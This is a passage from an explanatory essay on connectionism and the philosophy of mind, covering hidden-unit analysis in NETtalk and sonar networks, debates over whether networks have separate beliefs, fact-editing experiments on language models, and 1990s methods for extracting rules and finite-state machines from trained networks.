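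They also damaged the trained network. Adding a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight had little effect, although the average weight was only about 0.8 in size. Larger changes made performance worse gradually. DECtalk, a commercial program of the time, stored common and irregular words in a look-up table and used rules for the rest, so a programmer could delete one word from the table without affecting the others. NETtalk has no such table. But the damage test cannot show that NETtalk's knowledge of one word is inseparable from its knowledge of another, because random changes to all the weights would degrade that knowledge whether or not it was separable. Only a carefully chosen change could distinguish the two cases.

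Churchland and Sejnowski (1990), in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, describe how researchers analyzed the hidden units. The researchers sorted the inputs into 79 pairings of letter and sound, such as *c* pronounced as *k*, and averaged the activation of every hidden unit for each pairing. This gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space, one for each pairing. Typically about 15 of the 80 units were highly active for a pairing. The researchers then used cluster analysis, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two nearest points or groups.

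All the vowels fell on one branch and all the consonants on another. Within the vowels, pairings that began with the same letter grouped together. Consonants grouped more by sound, with *p* close to *b*. Networks that started from different random weights developed very different individual units, but their clusters were similar, especially for vowels. Some of this order may reflect the designers' codes, which already gave similar consonants similar output patterns. But nobody had programmed the hidden units to separate vowels from consonants, and the separation was not visible in the weights or in any single unit.

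Churchland and Sejnowski concluded that NETtalk works without symbols or rules for manipulating them. The clusters do not contradict this, because a cluster is a group of similar states, not an instruction. But they make it harder to claim that the network's knowledge has no structure. A phonetician would recognise the categories the clusters form, and a description that uses those categories is much shorter than a list of the network's 18,629 weights, though much less complete.

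A second network in the same article shows why one should not infer a unit's function from what activates it. Lehky and Sejnowski trained the network to calculate the curvature of a surface from its shading. Its hidden units helped calculate curvature, but they responded best to bars and edges of light, as many cells in the visual cortex do. Researchers usually suppose that such cells detect the boundaries of objects. The hidden units' role became clear only from their outgoing connections.

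### Rocks and metal cylinders

Paul Churchland took his simplest illustration of a divided activation space from a sonar network. In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained networks to distinguish the echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. The input was 60 numbers giving the energy in different frequency bands, and the two output units stood for cylinder and rock. They used 104 echoes for training and another 104 for testing.

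With 12 hidden units, the networks classified 90.4% of the new echoes correctly on average, compared with 73.1% for networks without hidden units. A simpler method, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar old one, scored 82.7%. Three trained human listeners scored between 88% and 97%, but they may have heard details missing from the 60 numbers.

Churchland, who presented the cylinder as an explosive mine, asked readers to imagine the hidden units' activations as a point in space. Training divides the space into a part for mines and a part for rocks, and a typical mine produces a point near the centre of the mine part. Recognising a mine consists of producing a point in that part, and the network never uses a sentence about what mines sound like.

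Although the network's knowledge was distributed, Gorman and Sejnowski could still describe some of what its hidden units did. They identified features of the echo that units responded to and traced these responses to patterns in the incoming weights.

The picture suits a category such as *mine* well, but it is less clear how it applies to the belief that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A region for keys and a region for refrigerators are not enough for that belief, since someone who wonders whether the keys are in the refrigerator, or hopes that they are not, uses the same two concepts. Churchland and Sejnowski acknowledged that language was a harder case and proposed to leave it until researchers understood simpler kinds of representation.

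They had other reasons for doubting that thinking consists of operations on inner sentences. People can recognise an object or answer a simple true-or-false question in about half a second. If each step in the brain takes about five milliseconds, there is time for only about 100 steps in a row, far too few for a conventional program. This is a good argument against a serial program, but Fodor and Pylyshyn had already pointed out that classical machines can carry out many symbolic operations at once.

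Churchland and Sejnowski also argued from animals and infants, who think without speaking. They saw no evidence that animals and infants have an inner language. But if only adult humans have one, adult thought works in an entirely different way, which would be a strange break in evolution. Fodor was willing to accept that animals have an inner language, so the argument was unlikely to persuade him.

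Their comparison with embryology is more persuasive. Some early embryologists reasoned that a complete baby must come from a complete miniature human in the sperm. The sperm and egg do contain structure, but their DNA looks nothing like a baby. Similarly, the processes that produce spoken sentences need not be structured like sentences. The comparison shows that sentence-like causes are unnecessary in principle, but it gives no evidence about which causes the brain has.

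### Sixteen propositions in one network

Ramsey and colleagues made the case against beliefs more exact by first setting out what people ordinarily assume about them. On this view, a belief has a definite content, is separate enough from other beliefs that a person can gain or lose it on its own, and can play a part in one piece of thinking but not in another.

Their example is Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is normally a fact about which belief he used, and that he may have used only one.

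They restricted their argument to networks that spread information over many weights and whose hidden units have no straightforward meaning. The network also had to be meant as a theory of how people think, not as a way of building a symbolic system. As an example, they trained a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode the subject of a proposition and eight encode the predicate. For instance, *dogs* is 11000011 and *have fur* is 00001111.

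The training set contained ten truths, such as *Dogs have fur* and *Fish have gills*, and six falsehoods, such as *Fish have fleas*. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every truth and below 0.1 for every falsehood. The network then gave the right answers for *Cats have legs* and *Cats have scales*, which were not in the training set.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way but added the proposition *Fish have eggs*. In the older models of memory, a researcher could have pointed to the new belief, but Networks A and B differed in many places. Each of the 68 weights can affect the answers to many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights. No single weight or unit stores *Fish have eggs*, and it seems to make no sense to ask whether that belief played a part in the network's answer to *Dogs have fur*.

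Ramsey and colleagues gave a further argument, which Fodor had suggested to them. According to common sense, people who believe that dogs have fur have something in common, and there can be psychological laws about them. But one could train endless different networks that all give the right answer to *Dogs have fur*. Ramsey and colleagues argued that these networks have nothing in common, in terms of units and weights, that would support a law.

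The codes let one simple rule give the right answer to all 17 propositions. The predicates true of dogs and cats (*fur*, *paws*, *fleas* and *legs*) each turn on at least four predicate units. *Scales*, *fins* and *gills* each turn on two, and *eggs* turns on three. The rule is to answer "true" for a dog or cat if at least four predicate units are on, and for a fish if fewer than four are.

A network needs only two hidden units to carry out this rule. The third and fourth input units are on for fish and off for dogs and cats. The first hidden unit has a weight of 1 from every predicate unit, a weight of −5 from each of the two fish inputs, and a threshold of 3.5, so it fires only for a dog or cat with at least four predicate units on. The second hidden unit has the opposite weights and a threshold of 6.5, so it fires only for a fish with fewer than four predicate units on. The output unit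 fires if either hidden unit does.

This hand-wired network has no separate part for *Dogs have fur*. Yet disconnecting the second hidden unit makes it answer "false" to everything about fish, while its answers about dogs and cats stay the same. Its knowledge therefore has separable parts, but each covers more than one proposition. Training may have given Network A a quite different solution, so we can't infer from this example what Network A contained. The example does show that a network can get all the answers right without storing 16 separate things, and that it can judge *Cats have legs* correctly without any reasoning about cats.

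Ramsey and colleagues conceded a more general weakness in their argument. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone inspecting the memory casually would find no sentence. The sentence is still a separate item, because someone who knew the system well could erase it without changing the rest of the text. Ramsey and colleagues had no proof that Network A lacked a hidden code of this kind. They agreed that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one.

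### Caloric or planets

Even if networks contain nothing that closely resembles a belief, beliefs may still exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy had been badly wrong about the planets without showing that there were no planets. Stephen Stich considered this difficulty in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, his 1988 commentary on Smolensky's article, and argued that mental symbols were less like planets than like caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier believed caused heat. The theory of caloric made successful predictions for decades, but physicists dropped the fluid when they explained heat as molecular motion, because nothing in the new theory was enough like a fluid.

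Suppose someone believes that the hippie touched the debutante and then learns that he did not. A symbolic model adds a "not" to an existing symbol structure. In a network, retraining changes weights throughout the system, and Stich thought there would usually be no stable group of elements that represented the proposition before and after. He reached the same conclusion about learning a new concept, such as *echidna*. He admitted that nobody has a general test for whether a new theory eliminates the things an old theory described or corrects our view of them, and that his verdict was a judgement call.

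Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski were more cautious about elimination than the Churchlands' reputation suggests. They noted that physicists reduced optics to the theory of electromagnetic radiation without concluding that light does not exist. In their view, whether scientists keep, revise or reject a category depends on how the theories develop together.

Some philosophers denied that connectionism threatens commonsense psychology. Bogdan (2015) describes it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not an early scientific theory of the mind, and holds that it makes no commitment to a particular mental architecture. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that connectionism may not vindicate commonsense psychology but denies that this makes it false. She points out that tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics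 does not vindicate our belief in them.

These replies defend human beliefs more easily than they answer the question about networks. If believing something requires only that a person behave and reason in certain ways, a lack of separate parts in Network A would not be evidence against human beliefs, but the network might still lack those parts.

### What believing networks have in common

One natural suggestion is that a belief is the pattern of activation that a proposition produces in the hidden units. In Network A, *Dogs have fur* produces one set of four activations, and every other proposition produces its own set. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern disappears as soon as the input changes. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time.

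The network's disposition to produce the pattern lasts longer than the pattern itself. Ramsey and colleagues objected that all such dispositions come from the same weights, so nothing makes one active and another idle on a given occasion. That may be true of Network A, but not of every network that behaves the same way. When the hand-wired network processes *Dogs have fur*, the unit that carries its knowledge of fish is off. We can therefore say that the network did not use that knowledge, though we cannot say the same of each individual proposition.

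In *Connectionist Minds* (1990), Andy Clark used cluster analysis to challenge the argument that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. Versions of NETtalk trained from different starting points group letters and sounds in similar ways, even though their individual weights look unrelated. Networks that believe dogs have fur might likewise form a genuine kind at a higher level of description, even if their weights show no common pattern. Clusters in activation space are part of connectionist theory, so this reply answers the claim that the theory has no vocabulary for what the networks share. However, NETtalk's clusters correspond to categories, and Clark's case would be stronger with clusters that corresponded to propositions.

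In 1995 Smolensky made his own case for belief, arguing that connectionist theory can state what networks with the same belief have in common. The geometry of weight space shows roughly how this could work. For a fixed architecture, all the weight settings that give an output above 0.9 for *Dogs have fur* form a region of weight space. The region may be oddly shaped, but a single mathematical condition defines it. A network that learns *Fish have eggs* and nothing else moves into one new region and stays within the regions for everything it already knew. In this sense, it can acquire one belief at a time even though all its weights change.

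Stich and Ted Warfield, who answered Clark and Smolensky in the same collection, did not accept that this rescued beliefs. By the standard Ramsey and colleagues had set, Smolensky's proposal does well at allowing people to gain beliefs one at a time, but poorly at allowing a single belief to act on its own. We can use a region to identify which networks have a belief, but not to determine what the belief does inside any of them. If Clouseau's brain lies both in the region for *The hotel is closed* and in the region for *The train is out of service*, we cannot tell from its position which belief he used to conclude that the butler was lying.

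### Comparing concepts in different networks

Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore pressed the problem of shared concepts in their 1992 book *Holism*. Two people's concepts can occupy similar positions only in spaces with the same dimensions. If one dimension of my space represents sweetness, one dimension of yours must too. To find it, we have to know already that something in your head has the same content as something in mine, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. If we define the dimensions as individual units or neurons instead, no two brains have the same space.

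Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered by comparing the distances between points within each network, which does not require matching the networks' dimensions. Suppose one network with two hidden units represents red as (0, 0), orange as (3, 0) and blue as (0, 4). Another, with three hidden units, represents them as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1). No unit in one network obviously corresponds to a unit in the other. But the distances from red to orange, red to blue and orange to blue are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second. The two lists are perfectly correlated, so the colours have the same arrangement in both networks.

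In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Laakso and Cottrell applied this method to networks they had trained to classify colours. The networks had different input codes for the same colours and different numbers of hidden units, but they developed similar arrangements of distances in their hidden layers. Paul Churchland had already used early results from this work to answer Fodor and Lepore.

The experiment refutes the idea that activation spaces with different dimensions cannot be compared, but it does not fully answer the question about content. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points to compare because they presented the same colours to every network. Three musical notes could also produce distances in the ratio 3:4:5 in a network with no concept of red. Content therefore has to depend on what causes the points as well as how they are arranged, and perhaps on what the network does next.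 This is a reasonable theory of concepts, but it means that geometry alone does not determine content. Like NETtalk's clusters, it also concerns concepts and does not address beliefs.

### Knowing a rule tacitly

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Martin Davies looked for something between a rule that a system stores explicitly and a rule that merely fits its behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the need for this middle ground with a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Its answers on a set of pictures might fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about pupil shape equally well, and then we could not tell from those answers which rule the network uses.

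Davies proposed that a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal mechanism is responsible for all the cases the rule covers. Budding's example is a network that completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in..." and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to..." with *Paris*. If the network tacitly knows where the tower is, one mechanism produces both answers, and interfering with it should change both, whereas a network that had only memorised the sentences would have a separate mechanism for each.

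One mechanism can handle all the cases only if the inputs share some property that triggers it. Davies thought that the inputs in networks with distributed representations share no such property, and he based this on Smolensky's coffee example. If the pattern for coffee changes from one context to another, nothing in the input is always there to trigger the mechanism for coffee. He therefore denied that these networks have tacit knowledge of rules.

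Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical in every case. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that similar patterns can trigger the same mechanism, which is all Davies's test requires. This looser requirement is sensible, since even a single threshold unit responds the same way to many different inputs. The earlier unit with twenty inputs fires whenever at least ten are on, so two patterns that fire it may have no active input in common. Davies was too quick to infer different causes from different patterns. But similar patterns only make a common mechanism possible, and we have to look inside the network to find out whether it exists.

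### Changing one fact

For that, Budding relies on an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They disrupted a language model's activations until it no longer correctly completed a sentence about, for example, the Eiffel Tower. They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain layers in the middle of the model, which they treated as a memory in which one pattern, the key, calls up another, the value. They changed the weights so that the key for the Eiffel Tower called up a different city. After they changed the tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it.

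A miniature memory shows how this can work even when every weight takes part in every fact. Let the key for the Eiffel Tower be (1, 1) and the key for the Brandenburg Gate be (1, −1). Let the value for Paris be (2, 0) and the value for Berlin be (0, 2). The weights

W = [1 1; 1 −1]

give the right city for each landmark. Write k for the tower's key, v for its present value and v* for the new value. The edit is

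W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v* − v is (−2, 2) and kᵀk is 2, so the edit adds [−1 −1; 1 1] and gives W′ = [0 0; 2 0]. The tower's key now produces (0, 2), which is Berlin, and the key for the Brandenburg Gate still produces (0, 2), as it did before. All four weights have changed, but only one association has. (Meng and colleagues used a more elaborate formula that also limits the effect on other keys.)

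Because changes in the weights are widespread, Stich had inferred that a network has no separate representation of a proposition. The miniature memory is a counterexample, since its two facts share all four weights and we can still change either fact without changing the other. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that the sentences in a word processor are separate in this way.

It works because the two keys do not overlap, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives zero. A third key, (1, 0), overlaps with both, so the edit unintentionally changes its output from (1, 1) to (0, 2). Real language models contain vast numbers of associations with overlapping patterns, so we would expect edits to be imperfect, and Budding reports that they are. Meng and colleagues' edits usually, but not always, carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged.

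The location of the facts is also uncertain. Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023 and found that edits in other layers could work just as well as edits in the places Meng and colleagues had identified. So an edit may succeed without changing the original memory, perhaps by adding a stronger signal that overrides it. In that case, it would show that a separate fact can be inserted into a model, but would reveal little about how the model had stored the old one. Budding accepts that the causes may be spread over several layers and calls the evidence preliminary. The evidence also comes from GPT-J, an early model by the standards of her article.

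### Concepts and propositions

Chalmers returned to the subject in *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025). He argued that researchers who study the insides of AI systems should try to find out what those systems believe, want and consider probable, as well as which concepts they represent. He proposed a goal he called thought logging, which is to record all of a system's relevant attitudes to propositions over time.

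This is harder than finding concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate a language model's activations into features, and may find one feature for the Eiffel Tower and another for Berlin. Both could be active when the model is processing the claim that the tower is in Berlin, the denial of it, or a question about it. As with *John loves Mary*, a list of active concepts does not show how they fit together or whether the system accepts the resulting proposition. Chalmers judged the existing methods to be partial steps towards such a log.

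A log of this kind would allow a much more direct test of the claim that networks have no separate beliefs than Ramsey and colleagues could perform in 1990. They were right that no single weight or hidden unit in Network A stored a proposition. But their general conclusion also required that no state spread over many weights could be separate, which they never established. The miniature memory is a counterexample to the idea that shared weights rule out separate states. The editing experiments suggest that language models come closer to the everyday picture of belief than Network A seemed to, because many of their factual associations can be changed without much effect on others.

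The part of the claim about Clouseau has held up best. To show that a language model concluded that the butler was lying from its belief about the train, and not from its belief about the hotel, researchers would have to identify both beliefs and trace the role each played in that conclusion. Changing where a model places the Eiffel Tower shows that an edit can affect later answers, but not that the model already had a separate belief about the tower that could affect one answer and play no part in another.

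## 1990s: extracting rules from trained networks

In 1991, Smolensky, Clayton McMillan and Michael Mozer designed a network whose weights could be turned into explicit rules. They called the approach the connectionist scientist game because it imitates a scientist who forms, tests and revises a hypothesis. The network first trains on examples. A procedure then converts its weights into if-then rules and writes the rules back into the network as new weights, and training resumes. If a rule is wrong, training moves the weights away from it, and the next conversion produces a different rule.

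*Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing* (McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, 1991) describes RuleNet, a network that learns to turn one string of symbols into another. A rule might be "if the first letter is A, swap the second and third letters". The weights for an exact swap are [0 1; 1 0]. If training has reached [0.2 0.9; 0.7 0.1], RuleNet's procedure replaces these weights with the nearest ones that represent a legal rule, in this case the exact swap. RuleNet learned and generalised better than the ordinary networks McMillan and colleagues compared it with.

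This does not conflict with Smolensky's hypothesis 8, which concerns intuitive knowledge, because the strings followed exact rules and the designers had built RuleNet so that its weights could come close to a rule. A harder test is to see how well rules describe a network that nobody has pushed towards them. Many researchers tried something like this in the 1990s, mostly for practical reasons. A doctor or a bank may not want to rely on a network without knowing what it has learned.

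### Rules that count

The obvious way to extract rules from a unit is to find every set of inputs that is enough to make it fire and write one rule for each. This can produce a huge number of rules, as it does for the unit that fires when ten of its twenty inputs are on. In one early attempt, Saito and Nakano limited each rule to four conditions and still obtained over 400 rules for a single output unit.

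Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that such lists often repeat one pattern. Suppose a unit for A has equal positive weights from B, C and D, and a negative weight of the same size from E. Four separate rules for A can then become one: "if at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E are true, then A". They designed a method, MofN, that looks for rules of this form directly. It has six steps:

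1. Group the weights into each unit by size, joining the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect whether the unit fires, or that never does so on the training examples.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
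6. Replace the weighted count with plain counts, unless this would take more than five rules.

In one of their examples, a unit has four weights that average 1.1 and three that average 6.1. If its threshold is 11, one large weight and all four small ones fall short at 10.5, while two large weights alone are enough at 12.2. The small weights therefore never affect whether the threshold is reached, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 remaining conditions".

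The sixth step can split one rule into several. Suppose a unit fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules describe this exactly: the unit fires if at least two conditions in the first group are true, if at least one in the first and two in the second are true, or if all three in the second are true.

### The DNA networks

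Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where the protein that begins copying a gene attaches. For this they used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it discards. For this they used 1,000 sequences, each 60 letters long.

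They built their initial networks from rules in the biological literature instead of starting with random weights. They translated the rules into units and strong connections, then added weak connections so that training could correct the rules. The rules needed correcting because they recognised none of the 53 promoters.

For promoters, the extracted rules classified new sequences about as accurately as the trained networks, and significantly more accurately than the rules from every other method in the comparison. For splice junctions, the rules' accuracy was again statistically indistinguishable from that of the networks.

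A rule set can be accurate without describing the network well, so Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network give the same answer. On the training examples, fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. The promoter rules agreed with the network on about 98% of the examples it got right but only 10% of those it got wrong. For splice junctions, the figures were 95% and 31%. The overall promoter figure should not be higher than both of its parts, so one of the three must be slightly off, perhaps because of averaging.

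The rules therefore describe what the network learned about promoters much better than they reproduce the network's behavior. Towell and Shavlik explain that many weak connections, none important alone, sometimes add up to a wrong answer. Extraction removes those connections and the errors they cause. In further tests on artificial problems, the extracted rules usually reached perfect accuracy with fewer training examples than the network did. Smolensky had predicted this kind of relationship between rules and network, in which a conceptual description is a good approximation and the departures from it come from influences below the level of the concepts.

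The rules are also short. One promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and MofN reduced it to nine rules. Towell and Shavlik called these "somewhat murky" because most still contain weights, but one requires only three of five particular letters at specified places. The rules also showed that the network had learned to ignore the published conditions on how the DNA twists, which a biologist can check.

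The method assumes that every unit is almost fully on or off, and that training does not change what a unit stands for. The second assumption is reasonable for a network built from a biologist's rules, because most of its hidden units start out standing for named concepts in those rules. It hardly applies to the distributed networks Smolensky had in mind, so the DNA results are weaker evidence about his thesis than the fidelity figures suggest.

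In 1995, Istvan Berkeley and colleagues reported on a network that classified simple logical arguments by type and judged whether each was valid. Its hidden units had not been labelled in advance. The researchers plotted each hidden unit's activation for every argument in the training set. For many units, the points fell into separate bands, and the arguments in a band shared a property that a logician would recognise, such as which connective appeared in a premise.

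Inputs that are either on or off would be expected to produce some banding. A unit with weights of 4, 0.1 and 0.1 can only receive totals close to 0 or close to 4, depending on whether the first input is on. The network also used unusual units that respond only to a narrow range of totals, and the network's inputs already encoded the connectives. Even so, the bands show that a hidden unit nobody designed can have states with a fixed meaning, in terms familiar to people who do the task. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had raised this question about Smolensky's networks.

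### From a network to a finite-state machine

Other researchers worked with recurrent networks, which process a string one symbol at a time. The hidden activations after each symbol feed into the next step, so they carry whatever the network retains of the string so far. The usual task was to learn a formal language, a set of strings defined by an exact rule. One such language contains every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.

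A finite-state machine can recognise this language with four states. Three of them record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. From these states, a 0 moves the machine to the next state and a 1 returns it to the first. The machine enters the fourth state after three 0s in a row and never leaves it.

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used networks in which each hidden unit changes according to

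S_i(t+1) = g(Σ_jk W_ijk S_j(t) I_k(t))

Here S_j(t) is the activation of hidden unit j at step t, I_k(t) is 1 if the current symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise, and g maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Only one input is on at a time, so each symbol in effect selects its own table of weights.

To extract a machine, they divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the activation space of N hidden units into q^N boxes. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate the procedure with two hidden units and q = 3, which gives nine boxes. The box containing the network's starting point becomes the machine's first state. Feeding in a 0 or a 1 from there shows which box the network moves to next. Each new box becomes a new state, and each move becomes an arrow between states. The search ends when no symbol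 leads to a new box, which in their example happens after six of the nine have been reached. A standard algorithm then merges states that always lead to the same answers, leaving a machine that accepts the strings without three 0s in a row.

Giles and colleagues also tried a language that they did not know, which a program had generated at random. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings, and three learned them all. Different values of q gave different machines, many with over 100 states, but one machine with ten states appeared repeatedly. They guessed that this was the right one, and the program confirmed it. The extracted machine makes no errors on strings of any length, while the networks misclassified up to about 1% of the strings of 15 symbols or fewer.

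Omlin and Giles repeated the comparison with 25 networks and longer strings. They kept only machines that classified all 1,000 training strings correctly, and for each network they separated the smallest of these machines from the rest.

| Strings tested | Errors by networks | Errors by smallest machines | Errors by other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
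| Random strings of length 100 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| Random strings of length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

This is a very good result for someone who wants to know the language, but it is evidence against the extracted machine as a description of the network. If a network gets 4.6% of the long strings wrong and the machine gets almost none wrong, the two must disagree on more than 4% of them. The machine describes what the network would do if its activations always stayed close to the points that stand for the states, but over a long string small errors accumulate and move the activations away from those points.

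In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, published the same year, Omlin and Giles proved that a simple algorithm can set a network's weights so that its activations remain stable instead of drifting in this way. Such a network follows its finite-state machine exactly on strings of any length. For the language above, the machine's states have plain descriptions such as "the string ends in two 0s", so the network has an exact description in the concepts of the task. But the algorithm works by writing the machine into the weights, which is what classicists mean by implementation.

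### Kolen's objection

John Kolen doubted that the networks contained the extracted machines. *Fool's Gold* starts from the standard computing definition of a state, under which a system is in the same state on two occasions only if it would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Two points in the same box of activation space may fail this test, however close they are.

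One of Kolen's examples doubles a number and discards the whole-number part. Starting from 0.300 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. Starting from 0.301 gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264 and 0.528. If the output is A below 0.5 and B above it, the two sequences agree for six steps and differ at the seventh. Smaller boxes only postpone the difference. Kolen also built a network with three hidden units that behaves the same way. He started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01, and after 50 steps they had spread throughout the region the network can reach. No finite set of boxes will give a reliable machine for such a network.

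His second argument concerns an observer who watches a dot on a spinning wheel and notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The notes alternate between runs of Rs and runs of Ls of about the same length. Across wheels of all speeds, these sequences form a language that no finite-state machine can recognize, because such a machine cannot compare two runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language moves up another level of complexity. The wheels have not changed, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

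Kolen's example is a weaker objection to rule extraction than it looks. The extra complexity arises only when Kolen pools wheels of every speed. A single wheel produces at most three kinds of double run in the first case, and a finite-state machine can describe those. Also, when a network is trained to accept or reject strings, the training fixes the meaning of its output unit, so the observer cannot choose what counts as the network's answer.

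But the observer chooses how to divide the hidden activations, and Omlin and Giles's results show that the choice matters. They extracted three different machines from one network, with q set to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They preferred the smallest. This works well for finding the language that produced the examples, but it gives no reason to think that the smallest machine describes the network most accurately. Kolen accepted extraction as an engineering method in which the network is thrown away once the machine is found.

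Some networks also learn languages that no finite-state machine can recognize, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén discuss in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. One such language consists of strings with some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A single unit could in principle keep count by starting at 1, halving its activation for every *a* and doubling it for every *b*. After *aaabbb* it is back at 1. If we divide its range into ten equal intervals, four *a*s (0.0625) and five *a*s (0.03125) fall into the same interval, and the extracted machine treats them as the same. Yet the rule "as many *b*s as *a*s" is exact, short and stated in ordinary terms. When one kind of extraction fails, the researcher may only have chosen the wrong kind of rule.

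### Short rules or faithful ones

Most extraction methods include a setting that trades the length of the rules against their fidelity to the network. For the machines above, that setting is q. Craven and Shavlik made it explicit in TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by repeatedly using the network to classify examples and stops when the tree reaches a chosen size. Towell and Shavlik thought the tradeoff was unavoidable for any reasonably complex network. They held that only an exact copy of the units and connections could rule out every difference between the rules and the network.

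Some results were better. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) reported that extraction could achieve very high fidelity on both textbook examples and practical problems. Success also depends a lot on what the rules can express. One of Towell and Shavlik's artificial problems asks whether exactly two of six conditions hold. Stating this takes 15 ordinary if-then rules with six conditions each, but a single rule is enough if it can say that at least two conditions hold and fewer than three do. Whenever the network learned this problem, MofN recovered the correct rule.

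Rule extraction has worked less well on larger networks. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracted "M of N" rules from each layer of several image networks and measured their error and length. In the final layer, rules that mention as few as three of 128 units could be over 99% accurate. In the inner layers, often no rule was both short and accurate. This is some of the best evidence that networks have no short description, though it covers only one form of rule, written in terms of the units of the layer below.

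In *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, Golea (1996) showed that finding the best rules is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time. Even checking a rule can be this hard. A network can represent a logical formula made of clauses, such as "(p or q) and (not-p or r)", by using one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that fires only when all the hidden units are on. The rule "the output is always off" is then true of the network exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, and deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is a classic hard problem. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) examines how hard it is to verify extracted rules.

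These results give some support to Smolensky's cautious claim in hypothesis 8c that exact conceptual descriptions are not generally tractable. But they concern the worst case, and rules may be much easier to extract from a particular trained network.

### Letting the network answer questions

A later method avoids much of Kolen's objection by defining states as he did. In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used an algorithm that Dana Angluin had published in 1987, with the trained network as the teacher. The algorithm treats two beginnings of a string as the same state until it finds an ending that makes the network accept one and reject the other. In the language of strings without three 0s in a row, the empty string and the string 0 seem alike at first because the network accepts both. But adding 00 to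 each gives 00, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects, so they must be different states.

The algorithm also requires a check that a finished machine matches the network, but the network can only classify one string at a time. Weiss and her colleagues therefore built a second, rougher machine by dividing up the activation space. When the two machines classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If the first machine was wrong, they used the string as a counterexample, which led to a new state. If the second was wrong, they divided the space more finely.

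The division now serves only to suggest strings to test. A poor choice wastes time or misses an error, but it cannot create a distinction that the network does not make. There is still a trade-off between the length of the description and its fidelity. If a network drifts on long strings, its wrong answers are part of its behavior, and a faithful machine needs more and more states to reproduce them.

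Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, instead start with a separate state for every prefix of every sample string, then merge states that appear equivalent. They recovered faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test cases. They were surprised that extraction worked better when training had continued after the network already classified everything correctly. This suggests that a network can become more like a finite automaton even when its accuracy doesn't change. Related work applies the question-and-answer approach to other kinds of rule. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks* (2022) derives rules with several conditions and one conclusion from networks trained on the records of liver cancer patients. Researchers now also convert small networks into program code.

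For networks of this size, then, the claim that there is no short description is usually false if a good approximation is enough. The claim that there is no exact conceptual description is better supported. The extracted rules and machines fit the task more closely than they fit the trained network, and the remaining disagreements come from small weights and drifting activations that can't be described in the terms of the task. But this is only a tendency of trained networks, since Omlin and Giles could build networks that have an exact description.

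### Is a working network a theory?

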